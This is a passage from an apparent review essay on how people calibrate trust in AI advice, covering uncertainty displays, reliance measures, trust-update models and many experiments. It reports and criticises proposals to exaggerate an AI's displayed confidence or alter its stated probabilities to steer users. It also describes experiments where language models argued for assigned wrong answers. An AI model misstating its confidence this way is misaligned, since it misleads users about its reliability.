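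They apply this criticism to Guo and colleagues' method, which assumes known payoffs and an ideal answer for each case. They think the method works only because the hard part of the decision is already done. Researchers may also turn a large-world problem into a small-world one to run an experiment, and then learn little about the original problem.

The best reply is that the hiker's decision was badly specified, and decision theory helps to show how. The AI answered a question about distance, but the hiker also cared about safety. Suppose the left path is half an hour shorter but carries a 5% risk of injury, compared with 1% on the right, and the hiker considers an injury as bad as losing 100 hours. The extra 4% risk is equivalent to losing four hours, far more than the half hour saved. The AI's answer was reliable evidence about distance, but it was a mistake to treat it as a recommendation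 about which path to take.

This reply doesn't require exact numbers. The right path is still the better choice as long as the hiker considers an injury worse than losing 12.5 hours. Many large decisions also contain smaller questions with checkable answers, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Calibration is useful for those questions even if the choice of treatment depends on the patient's values.

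However, Bayes' rule can't supply a consideration, such as shelter, that nobody has thought of. The reply is weakest when people use an AI to decide what they want, such as a longer life or a more comfortable one, because no record of past right answers can then establish how far to trust the AI. Benk and Sokol propose that AIs should help people set out their goals and options before recommending anything, but they don't test whether this leads to better decisions.

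## Does showing uncertainty help people rely on the AI in the right cases?

People follow an AI more often when it displays high confidence than when it displays low confidence, but the effect on the quality of their decisions is less reliable. A display can help people choose between their own answer and the AI's only if the AI's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, and the person can do better than the AI when its confidence is low. In several experiments, at least one of these conditions did not hold.

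### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's recommendation and then answer again. Researchers can calculate several measures from the two answers:

- The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the participant adopts the AI's answer.
- Final agreement is the share of all final answers that match the AI's.
- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the final answer matches.
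- The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that it doesn't match.
- Joint accuracy is the share of final answers that are right.

Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person working alone is right on 65. Their first answers agree on 60 questions, and 50 of those shared answers are right. Of the 40 disagreements, the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15. The table compares three displays. The person switches to the AI's answer on 40% of disagreements with the first display and 80% with the second, and both rates are the same whether the AI is right or wrong. With the third, the person switches on 15 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right and on only 1 of the 15 where it is wrong.

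| Display | Switch rate | Final agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 40% | 76% | 64% | 20% | 69% |
| Persuasive display | 80% | 92% | 88% | 7% | 73% |
| Informative display | 40% | 76% | 44% | 13% | 79% |

More agreement with the AI does not necessarily mean better trust calibration. The persuasive display raises agreement by 16 points, but the person would be even more accurate if they copied the AI every time, which gives 75% accuracy. The informative display raises accuracy by 10 points without changing agreement.

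With two possible answers, the measures fit together in one formula:

joint accuracy = 1 − aU − (1 − a)O,

where a is the AI's accuracy, U is the under-reliance rate and O is the over-reliance rate. If the AI is usually right, under-reliance has more weight, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people are choosing better. To detect trust calibration, researchers have to check whether people switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

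### A confidence score beside each answer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 online workers to guess whether people in a 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed for each one how many in ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each profile, they gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, chose between their answer and the AI's, and learned whether each was right. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

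Half the participants also saw how many times in ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these probabilities were well calibrated. They used equal numbers of profiles from five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than usual. The AI was therefore right on 75% of the profiles, compared with 84% in an ordinary test. People working alone were right on 65%.

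Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw scores switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Below that, the scores made little difference, although participants seemed slightly less willing to switch when confidence was under 60%. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

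Joint accuracy didn't rise, however. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, people had usually given the same answer already, so being more willing to switch to its answer affected few cases. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better, since the AI was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence.

Under the decision rule, the best policy was therefore to follow the AI every time, and a confidence score couldn't improve on that. A score is much more useful to someone who knows things the AI doesn't. The researchers tried to give half the participants this advantage by withholding marital status from their AI, but this lowered its accuracy in ordinary tests by only one point, so the extra fact was of very little use.

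A second experiment tested explanations instead of scores. Nine participants saw a chart with a bar for each attribute, showing how far that attribute had pushed the AI's prediction up or down. They switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as people had done with no extra information, and their accuracy didn't improve. To see from the chart that the AI was unsure, they would have had to add up the bars and notice that they nearly cancelled out. In two doubtful cases the researchers describe, marital status was the AI's main reason for predicting a high income. That reason looks sensible whether or not the prediction is reliable. A test on nine people can't rule out a moderate benefit, and a different kind of explanation might have worked better.

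### Showing a whole distribution

When the AI predicts a quantity, it can show a posterior predictive distribution instead of a single number. A predicted rent of $2,500 might mean that the rent is almost certainly within $100 of that figure, or that it is probably close to either $2,250 or $2,750. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) examines how people respond to such differences.

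The 95 participants, mostly students and researchers, estimated the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups also saw a probability curve. For one group, this was a narrow bell with a standard deviation of $80. The other three saw a wide bell, a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks, all with a standard deviation of $250. The predicted rent was always at the curve's mean, so the two-peaked curve gave it very little probability.

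Participants who saw a curve showing the model's uncertainty tended to finish closer to its prediction than those who saw none, even if the curve was wide or had two peaks. Those who saw a narrow bell curve finished closest. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty can persuade people to agree with a model, whatever the uncertainty looks like.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.07, which means that if the displays had no effect, about 7% of such experiments would produce a difference at least this large. Researchers usually require less than 5%. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how far participants moved from their first estimates.

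Even if the effect is real, it may not be a mistake. Suppose a participant's own estimate has a standard deviation of $250 and its error is independent of the model's. A Bayesian would move a fraction of the way to the model's prediction equal to

own variance ÷ (own variance + model's variance).

Participants should have moved 91% of the way toward the model's estimate if they saw the narrow curve, and 50% if they saw the wide one. Those who saw no curve had to guess how uncertain the model was. If they guessed $500, they should have moved only 20% of the way, so even the wide curve would have given them good reason to move further.

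The experiment also could not measure whether the displays made people more accurate. The researchers drew the curves by hand, so the widths had no connection with the model's real errors. They also treated the model's predictions as the true rents when they awarded $30 bonuses for the most accurate estimates. This rewarded agreement with the model, so anyone who sensibly distrusted a wide curve would have scored worse. Participants saw listed rents for three practice apartments but got no feedback on the other seven.

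*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found clearer signs of a benefit. Its 445 participants predicted incomes, credit risks or students' results. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with its uncertainty. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy considerably, and adding the uncertainty raised it slightly further (p = 0.049). Participants who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging when their own answers were right.

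A second experiment, with 600 people, compared ways of drawing the uncertainty. Participants saw either a needle or a plot made of dots, and each display showed either a single probability or a full distribution. None of the four versions produced better decisions than the others.

To produce these estimates, Marusich and colleagues made 100 copies of each case with small random changes, ran them all through the AI and recorded how much its probabilities varied. Before showing the estimates to anyone, they checked them against the true answers using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1). No deployed system could have this advantage, because nobody knows the true answer when the recommendation arrives. The researchers say they designed the method only for experiments with people, so their result is evidence of what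 good uncertainty estimates could do.

The small gain in accuracy is weaker evidence that people followed the AI in the right cases. Only 7 of the 148 participants who saw uncertainty were more accurate than the AI that advised them, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. Since the AI was more accurate than nearly everyone, people could have made the same gain just by following it more often.

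### When the display is wrong

An AI sometimes displays high confidence in a wrong answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much harm this does by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles and labelled its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. The label fitted the answer for eight puzzles (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), was reversed for seven, and was medium for the other five.

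Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. Reversed labels made people more likely both to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one and to keep a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. For the second mistake, the odds of keeping the wrong answer divided by the odds of accepting the correction were 0.54 with fitting labels and 6.29 with reversed ones. A ratio above 1 means that keeping the wrong answer was more common.

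Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label calibrated if it fits the answer, meaning high for a correct answer and low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it doesn't. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense still gets some of its high-confidence answers wrong, so the 20-point gain came from better information than any real system could provide. Participants saw both kinds of label in the same session. Only 8 of the 15 high and low labels fitted the answer, so overall they were barely more informative than a coin toss, yet people still acted on them. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences in difficulty between puzzles may explain part of the result.

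Participants' opinions of the advice depended more on how confident it sounded than on whether the confidence was justified. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with fitting confidence labels scored 2.21, and advice with reversed labels scored 2.09. A developer who relied on such ratings would have a reason to make the AI sound more certain than is justified.

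Medical experts can also accept wrong AI predictions. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts looked at nine microscope images of blood cells, each with an AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had chosen three of those six because their uncertainty scores were low. No group worked without scores, so we can't tell whether the scores made the experts more or less likely to accept a wrong prediction.

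The experts then saw which parts of each image had contributed to the AI's uncertainty. This information generally moved their confidence in the right direction when the original score was appropriate, but the results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, an expert became more confident in one of these wrong predictions because the AI's sources of uncertainty matched their own.

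### Changing the number to suit the reader

People may misjudge even a well-calibrated probability. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

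The constant γ sets the strength of the distortion. Earlier researchers estimated γ = 0.71 from American respondents, and at that value people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried reversing the distortion in advance. Their system would display 90% when the real probability was about 79%, so that people would act as though it were 79%.

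In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. In both tasks, ordinary calibration hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions, but calibration with an extra correction made them follow more closely. People's stated trust in the system didn't change noticeably. Ordinary calibration may have made little difference because the original probabilities were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, a small change for someone answering on a five-point scale.

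Following predictions more closely doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and Nizri and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. The correction also makes the displayed number false. In the running example, a person should follow the AI if its chance of error is below 11%. If the real chance is 17%, the corrected display would show about 10%. Someone who took that number literally would follow the AI when they should ask for a review. People distort probabilities to different degrees, so one correction can't suit them all, and a trained user who calculates with the number may not need any.

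A cruder approach is to exaggerate the AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which this sometimes improved people's accuracy. That could happen if people follow a good AI too rarely. But this approach also exaggerates the AI's confidence in its wrong answers, and Mozannar and colleagues object that it deliberately misleads people about what the AI can do.

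### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other three groups saw one display: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was less sure of. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

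Shading the words raised final agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so under-reliance fell by about 6 points and over-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, these changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed about the same. The shading had an effect like that of the persuasive display in the worked example, and it would have looked helpful if the AI had usually been right.

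Showing uncertainty scores for each step didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it led them to check less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and ran searches on 25% instead of 34%. Checking less can be reasonable, since checks take time and many are unnecessary. People who saw these scores searched on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, which suggests they skipped some of the less useful searches. However, average accuracy didn't differ reliably across the four groups, ranging from 61.7% to 65.7%.

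The experiment can't completely separate the effects of the level of detail and the quality of the scores. The shading came from the probability the model gave each word, which partly reflects how many ways there are to phrase a claim, while the other scores were numbers the model generated about itself. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers with good scores, because they wanted to reproduce what users normally see. They suggest that accuracy may not have improved because language models are often too confident in their wrong answers.

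### Describing where the AI is weak

Another approach is to teach people when the AI tends to make errors before they use it. A driver might learn, for example, that the AI often misses traffic lights in heavy rain. This could help even when the AI's confidence is misleading, if the person recognises the situation.

Mozannar and colleagues' method chooses which regions to teach by how much each lesson would improve people's decisions. For each region, it adds up the losses from people's existing habit of following or ignoring the AI, and subtracts the losses they would have under a new rule. If the habit leads to 20 errors in a region and the rule would lead to 8, the gain is 12. Teaching a region where people already ignore a bad AI gains nothing. The method also requires the same advice to suit most cases in a region, and excludes regions that are too small or too large.

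In an experiment on finding traffic lights in noisy photographs, people who took the lesson were 5.2% more accurate with the AI's help than people who didn't. In another, on multiple-choice questions, the lesson had no effect. Showing people advice on when to rely on the AI, without the lesson, made them do worse on these questions. The lesson may have helped only with the photographs because people can easily see whether a photograph is dark or blurred, but find it harder to tell which kind of question they are reading. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants had to work out the AI's weak regions from examples. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

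Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared information about regions with confidence scores. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases. The researchers found its weak regions by training a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict the AI's errors. One group of participants saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people.

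| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Their averages were also slightly higher than the AI's 80%. The two groups' averages differed by one percentage point, or less than half a question out of 40, so neither display was clearly better.

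This comparison couldn't test whether regions help find errors that the confidence score misses, which is the main reason for using them. The researchers chose cases where the two figures were either both above 80% or both below it, so the displays always gave the same kind of warning. Participants also saw only a percentage for similar people, without a description of what those people had in common, so they couldn't learn the kind of rule that Mozannar and colleagues intended people to apply elsewhere.

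The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. On four of these, both figures were suitably low, and participants who saw either one were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw only its answer. On the other four, the figures were misleadingly high, and participants who saw either one were more likely to follow it. This trade-off was worthwhile here because every mistake counted equally. In a hospital, it could do more harm than good if the high-confidence errors included the most dangerous ones.

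### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different sources of uncertainty and measures of success.

| Study | Source of the uncertainty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Classifier's own probabilities | No reliable change |
| McGrath and colleagues | Curves drawn by hand | Not separable from agreement |
| Marusich and colleagues | Variation across altered copies, checked against the answers | Small gain |
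| Fregosi and colleagues | Labels written by the researchers | Large gain if fitting, almost none if reversed |
| Behzad and colleagues | Average of many decision trees, or past accuracy on similar cases | Gain over working alone |
| Nizri and colleagues | Neural network's probabilities, with corrections | Not measured |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Language model's word probabilities and stated scores | No reliable change |
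| Wang and colleagues | Error in reconstructing the input | No comparison group |

Whether showing uncertainty helps probably depends most on the quality of the estimates. The clearest gains came from labels that researchers had matched to the right answers and from estimates they had checked against those answers. Showing language models' ordinary scores produced no gain. A better display can't make up for poor estimates, and in the one experiment that compared displays of good estimates, the choice of display made no difference.

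The task also matters, because a warning is useful only if the person can give a better answer than the AI. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people predicting incomes were 10 points less accurate than the AI. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, which also used income predictions, people were only 2 points less accurate, so they had more to contribute when the AI was unsure. The experiments also made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared 36 people who saw confidence scores with 36 who didn't, too few to detect a small gain reliably. Behzad and colleagues compared each display with working without any AI, which is an easier standard to beat.

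The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed that skill alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the rent experiment, the 67 participants who had lived off campus in or around Cambridge made better first estimates and revised them less, but their final estimates were about as close to the model as everyone else's.

Feedback may help people learn how much to rely on a score. In three experiments, by Zhang, Marusich and Behzad and their respective colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every case. Participants made better decisions with the displays tested by Marusich's and Behzad's teams, but those in Zhang's experiment gained nothing from the scores, and feedback can't supply knowledge that a person lacks. Outside experiments, feedback may also be slow or missing. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

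None of these experiments used uncertainty from a Bayesian model. McGrath and colleagues presented their curves as posterior predictive distributions, but no model had calculated them. Marusich and colleagues borrowed the idea of averaging over possible inputs, but used an ordinary classifier and chose the size of the random changes themselves. People see only the number or the curve, so they would probably respond similarly to a Bayesian estimate of the same quality.

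A Bayesian estimate should be most useful on unfamiliar cases, where ordinary confidence is often too high, but none of these experiments was designed to test people on such cases. A direct test could mix familiar cases with unfamiliar ones like the one in the running example. Some participants would see an ordinary confidence score and others a Bayesian one, and the researchers would compare how often each group followed the AI's wrong recommendations on the unfamiliar cases.

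## How does trust change as people see the AI succeed and fail?

People who regularly use an AI judge it by its record, whether or not it displays a confidence score. In experiments, they rely on it less after learning that it was wrong, but their reliance hardly changes when nobody tells them the right answers. They also tend to carry trust over from cases where the AI does well to cases where it doesn't.

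### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, which testers also use for an unknown error rate. Each person has two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, and their trust is the mean, α ÷ (α + β). Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. A tester who only counts results would set both weights to 1. People's weights can differ, and Guo and Yang found that the failure weight was usually larger.

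Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, so trust is 67%, and the weights are 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. One success raises trust to 120/170, or 71%, while one failure lowers it to 100/200, or 50%. Later results matter less, because the totals keep growing. If the AI is right with probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × w_s ÷ [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f].

For the AI in the running example, which is right 95% of the time, this gives 88%. Someone who took that figure literally would estimate a 12% chance of error, just above the 11% threshold, and ask for a review of every case. Reviewing every case has an average loss of 11.0, compared with 5.0 for always following the AI. Giving extra weight to failures can therefore cause under-reliance that persists however much experience people have.

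The model has four unknowns for each person: the two starting totals and the two weights. Guo and Yang choose the values that best explain the person's own trust reports, starting from a prior based on other people's values. They tested this on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each person reported their trust after each of 100 trials.

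To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38 participants, the person's first ten trust reports, and one more report every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier models, which the researchers adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The new model's error rose to 0.085 when the person reported only every 25 trials, so it still depends on asking people regularly about their trust.

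The model also didn't fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung widely from trial to trial, and four almost always reported very low trust however well the drones did. The model predicts only how much trust people report, not how much they rely on the drones.

### A good record on the wrong cases

Suppose a new user of the AI in the running example sees it succeed on 20 familiar cases. With a uniform prior and equal weights, their belief in its reliability is 21/22, or about 95%. The next case is unfamiliar. If they apply the same belief, they estimate a 5% chance of error and follow the recommendation. The real chance of error is 41%, so the expected loss is 41, compared with 11 for a review. More experience won't fix this, because a single belief about all cases settles near 95%.

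The user could instead keep a separate belief for each kind of case. With a uniform prior for unfamiliar cases, their estimated chance of error starts at 50%, and they would correctly ask for a review. But they would also ask for a review in every other new kind of case until the AI had succeeded on eight cases of that kind. If a kind makes up 1% of all cases, eight successes take about 800 cases to collect.

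People are unlikely to start from nothing on each new kind of case, so a long record of success makes it harder for them to notice a kind of case the AI often gets wrong. If the user counts the AI's 20 successes as evidence about unfamiliar cases too, and then starts tracking those cases separately, the estimated chance of error on them rises above 11% after about five unfamiliar cases, two of them errors. Since one case in ten is unfamiliar, that takes about 50 cases in all. After 200 successes, it takes about 71 unfamiliar cases, 29 of them errors, or roughly 710 cases in all.

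An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* shows that an AI's advice can lead people into mistakes they would rarely make on their own. People classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on one particular mix. They misclassified 35% of those samples, while people without the AI misclassified only 4%. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes lowered the error rate only to 32%. The warning made more difference in the second phase, where the error rate on these samples was 15% with it and 24% without it.

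In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had used an AI that made systematic errors kept making more of those errors than people who had worked without it, even after the researchers took the AI away. A reviewer who has worked with an AI for years may therefore have learned to make the same errors, and would then be little help in catching them.

### After a run of errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to measure how long an AI's errors reduce users' trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

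One group saw informative confidence scores throughout. A second group saw ten informative scores, then five confident wrong answers, then 45 more informative scores. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the five errors, the second group earned 4.0 cents per question, while the first earned 5.2. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell less than the second group's, and they earned 4.2 cents per question.

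Some lasting loss of trust is reasonable here. The AI was right on about 70% of the ordinary questions. Someone who counted its successes and failures from a uniform prior would estimate its accuracy at 69% after 60 ordinary questions, but at 64% if five of the 60 had been extra errors. Participants couldn't know that the extra errors had stopped permanently. In a version with nine confident errors, their accuracy in judging the AI's answers recovered from 72% up to question 40 to 84% after that, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. The game took about seven minutes, so it can't show whether the effect would last for days.

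The researchers also mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions in the other. People therefore kept partly separate beliefs about the AI's reliability in each subject, much as evidence about one group partly shifts the estimates for another under a hierarchical prior. In the running example, this kind of sharing would mean that successes on familiar cases make people trust the AI too much on unfamiliar ones, and that errors on unfamiliar cases make them doubt it on the 900 familiar cases, where it is nearly always right.

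In Guo and Yang's model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, because the model adds up their weights. The model also treats all failures alike. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested both points with 364 people, who played the part of a military operator or a social media moderator. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one, flagging something harmless as dangerous. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

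Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. The evidence on severity is stronger than the evidence on timing. All the reliable differences between pairs of conditions were in the military setting, and none was between a serious mistake at the end and one at the beginning. Severity should matter to a decision-maker mainly through C, the loss from a mistake, because one serious error in 14 isn't evidence of a higher error rate than one mild error in 14.

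In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) made an AI's advice worse and then better again. They had 131 people sort images into two categories, such as real and AI-generated photographs, first alone and then with simulated advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

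People's stated trust didn't change noticeably when accuracy fell to 75%. It dropped after accuracy fell further to 60% and 45%, and it didn't recover when the advice improved. The paper's abstract says trust rose, but this appears to be a mistake, because the results section and Peters, in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, both say it fell.

Peters and Scharlau also measured how well people told the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 means guessing. The score fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 while the advice was bad, then returned to 2.0. People went back to using the advice as well as before, although the trust ratings alone would have suggested lasting harm. The researchers had told about half the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This didn't improve their results, and they gained slightly less from the advice when it was right.

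### Learning without feedback

All of these models assume that people find out when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

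| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued against their answer. In both settings, the model's record affected trust only among people who had learned the right answers. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce trust in the model. The 10-point gap in the last row was too small to be reliable.

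People without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the model that was always right as mistaken less often than the others, but this didn't affect whether they followed it on the last question.

Many of the 67% who gave up a right answer in the third experiment chose sensibly given what they knew, even though the figure looks like serious over-reliance. The researchers had picked the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two, which gave participants good reason to doubt their own confidence. The model had been right on all four. Starting from a uniform prior, these results imply a 3/6, or 50%, chance that a participant's next confident answer would be right, and a 5/6, or 83%, chance for the model's. The mistake was to treat the model's four successes as evidence about a fifth question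 that was unlike the first four.

Trust in the models also started high. In a fourth experiment, participants got feedback and talked either to GPT-5 or to a person instructed to argue for an assigned answer. At the first disagreement, GPT-5 changed people's answers 83% of the time and the human advisers 50%. Four right answers raised GPT-5's rate only to 90%, while two right and two wrong lowered it to 55% on the last question. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting an AI and lose trust as they see it fail. If so, people who get no feedback will rely on the AI too much, because they keep the high trust they started with.

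The models' answers in these experiments were meant to persuade, which made the wrong ones harder to spot than ordinary errors. But participants considered only one question at a time and were warned in the instructions that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

### When the cases or the AI change

A belief based on past cases can also go out of date. Suppose a user has followed the AI in the running example through 1,000 cases and has seen 50 errors. Then the share of unfamiliar cases rises to half, which raises the overall error rate to 21%. A user with one belief about all cases would need to see about 590 more cases, with about 124 errors, before their estimate of the error rate passed 11%. A user with separate beliefs for familiar and unfamiliar cases would not need to relearn anything, because the error rate on each kind has not changed.

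Separate beliefs give no such protection when the AI changes. Suppose an update lowers the overall error rate from 5% to 4% but changes which cases the AI gets wrong. It now errs on only 1% of the cases that used to be unfamiliar, but on 31% of one group of 100 cases that it used to handle well.

| Cases per 1,000 | Old error rate | New error rate | User's habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 familiar | 1% | 1% | Follow |
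| 100 familiar, now in the error region | 1% | 31% | Follow |
| 100 formerly unfamiliar | 41% | 1% | Review |

Before the update, a user who had learned the old pattern had an average loss of 2.0 per case. If they keep the same habits afterward, the AI's 39 errors on cases where they follow it add 3,900 to their total loss, and their 100 reviews, most of them now unnecessary, add 1,100. Their average loss rises to 5.0 even though the AI is more accurate. A newcomer who follows the AI every time has an average loss of 4.0.

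Relearning is slow here too. A user who had already seen 100 successes and no errors on the affected kind of case would need about 52 more cases of that kind to reach the threshold, or about 520 cases of all kinds. Guo and Yang's model has the same weakness, because they assume that the AI's ability is constant. Starting a fresh count after each update would help, as long as the developer tells users that the AI has changed. Telling them which answers had changed would help even more, because they could keep what they had learned about the rest.

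### Algorithms that learn whom to follow

Software can do some of this record-keeping. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that makes a choice, receives a reward that depends on the choice and the circumstances, and learns which choice is best in each situation. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, apply it to advice. Their program uses the details of the case, the person's opinion and the AI's opinion to estimate which answer will bring the highest reward. It then marks each opinion as one to trust or not, depending on whether it matches that answer.

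One version, called LinUCB, predicts the reward for each answer with a weighted sum of the details. It adds a bonus where it has little data and picks the answer with the highest total. The bonus makes it try answers whose value is still uncertain.

Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration by regret, the reward the best answers would have earned minus the reward the team earned. They treat zero regret as perfect calibration, which is too strict. The best policy in the running example, reviewing only unfamiliar cases, still leads to 9 errors by the AI and 10 by the reviewer in every 1,000 cases. Under this measure, those 19 errors count as miscalibration, although nobody with the same information could have avoided them. Comparing people with the best available policy would be fairer.

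The researchers ran their program on recorded decisions from three earlier studies. In one, 21 endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses of bowel growths from 504 videos. A right diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point.

| Who decides | Points |
|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 |
| Endoscopists with the AI's advice | 5,979 |
| AI alone | 6,303 |
| Bandit using a decision tree | 4,380 |
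| Bandit using LinUCB | 6,887 |
| Bandit using a neural network | 7,858 |

The neural network was right about 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the endoscopists with advice. But the decision tree did worse than the endoscopists alone, and the best of the three algorithms was different in each study, so a hospital would have to find out which to use before relying on it. The results may also be too optimistic. Each video appears about 17 times in the data, so the program may partly have learned the answers for particular videos, which wouldn't help with a new patient. No endoscopist saw the program's suggestions, so the study can't show whether doctors would follow them.

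The program also has to learn promptly and accurately whether each answer was right. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that rewards may in practice be late, unreliable or missing. For example, the program might advise on thousands of other patients before it learns whether one diagnosis was right. Reviewing a small random share of the accepted recommendations can provide faster feedback and reveal errors that people would miss if they checked only the cases they already doubted.

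### Warnings while the AI is in use

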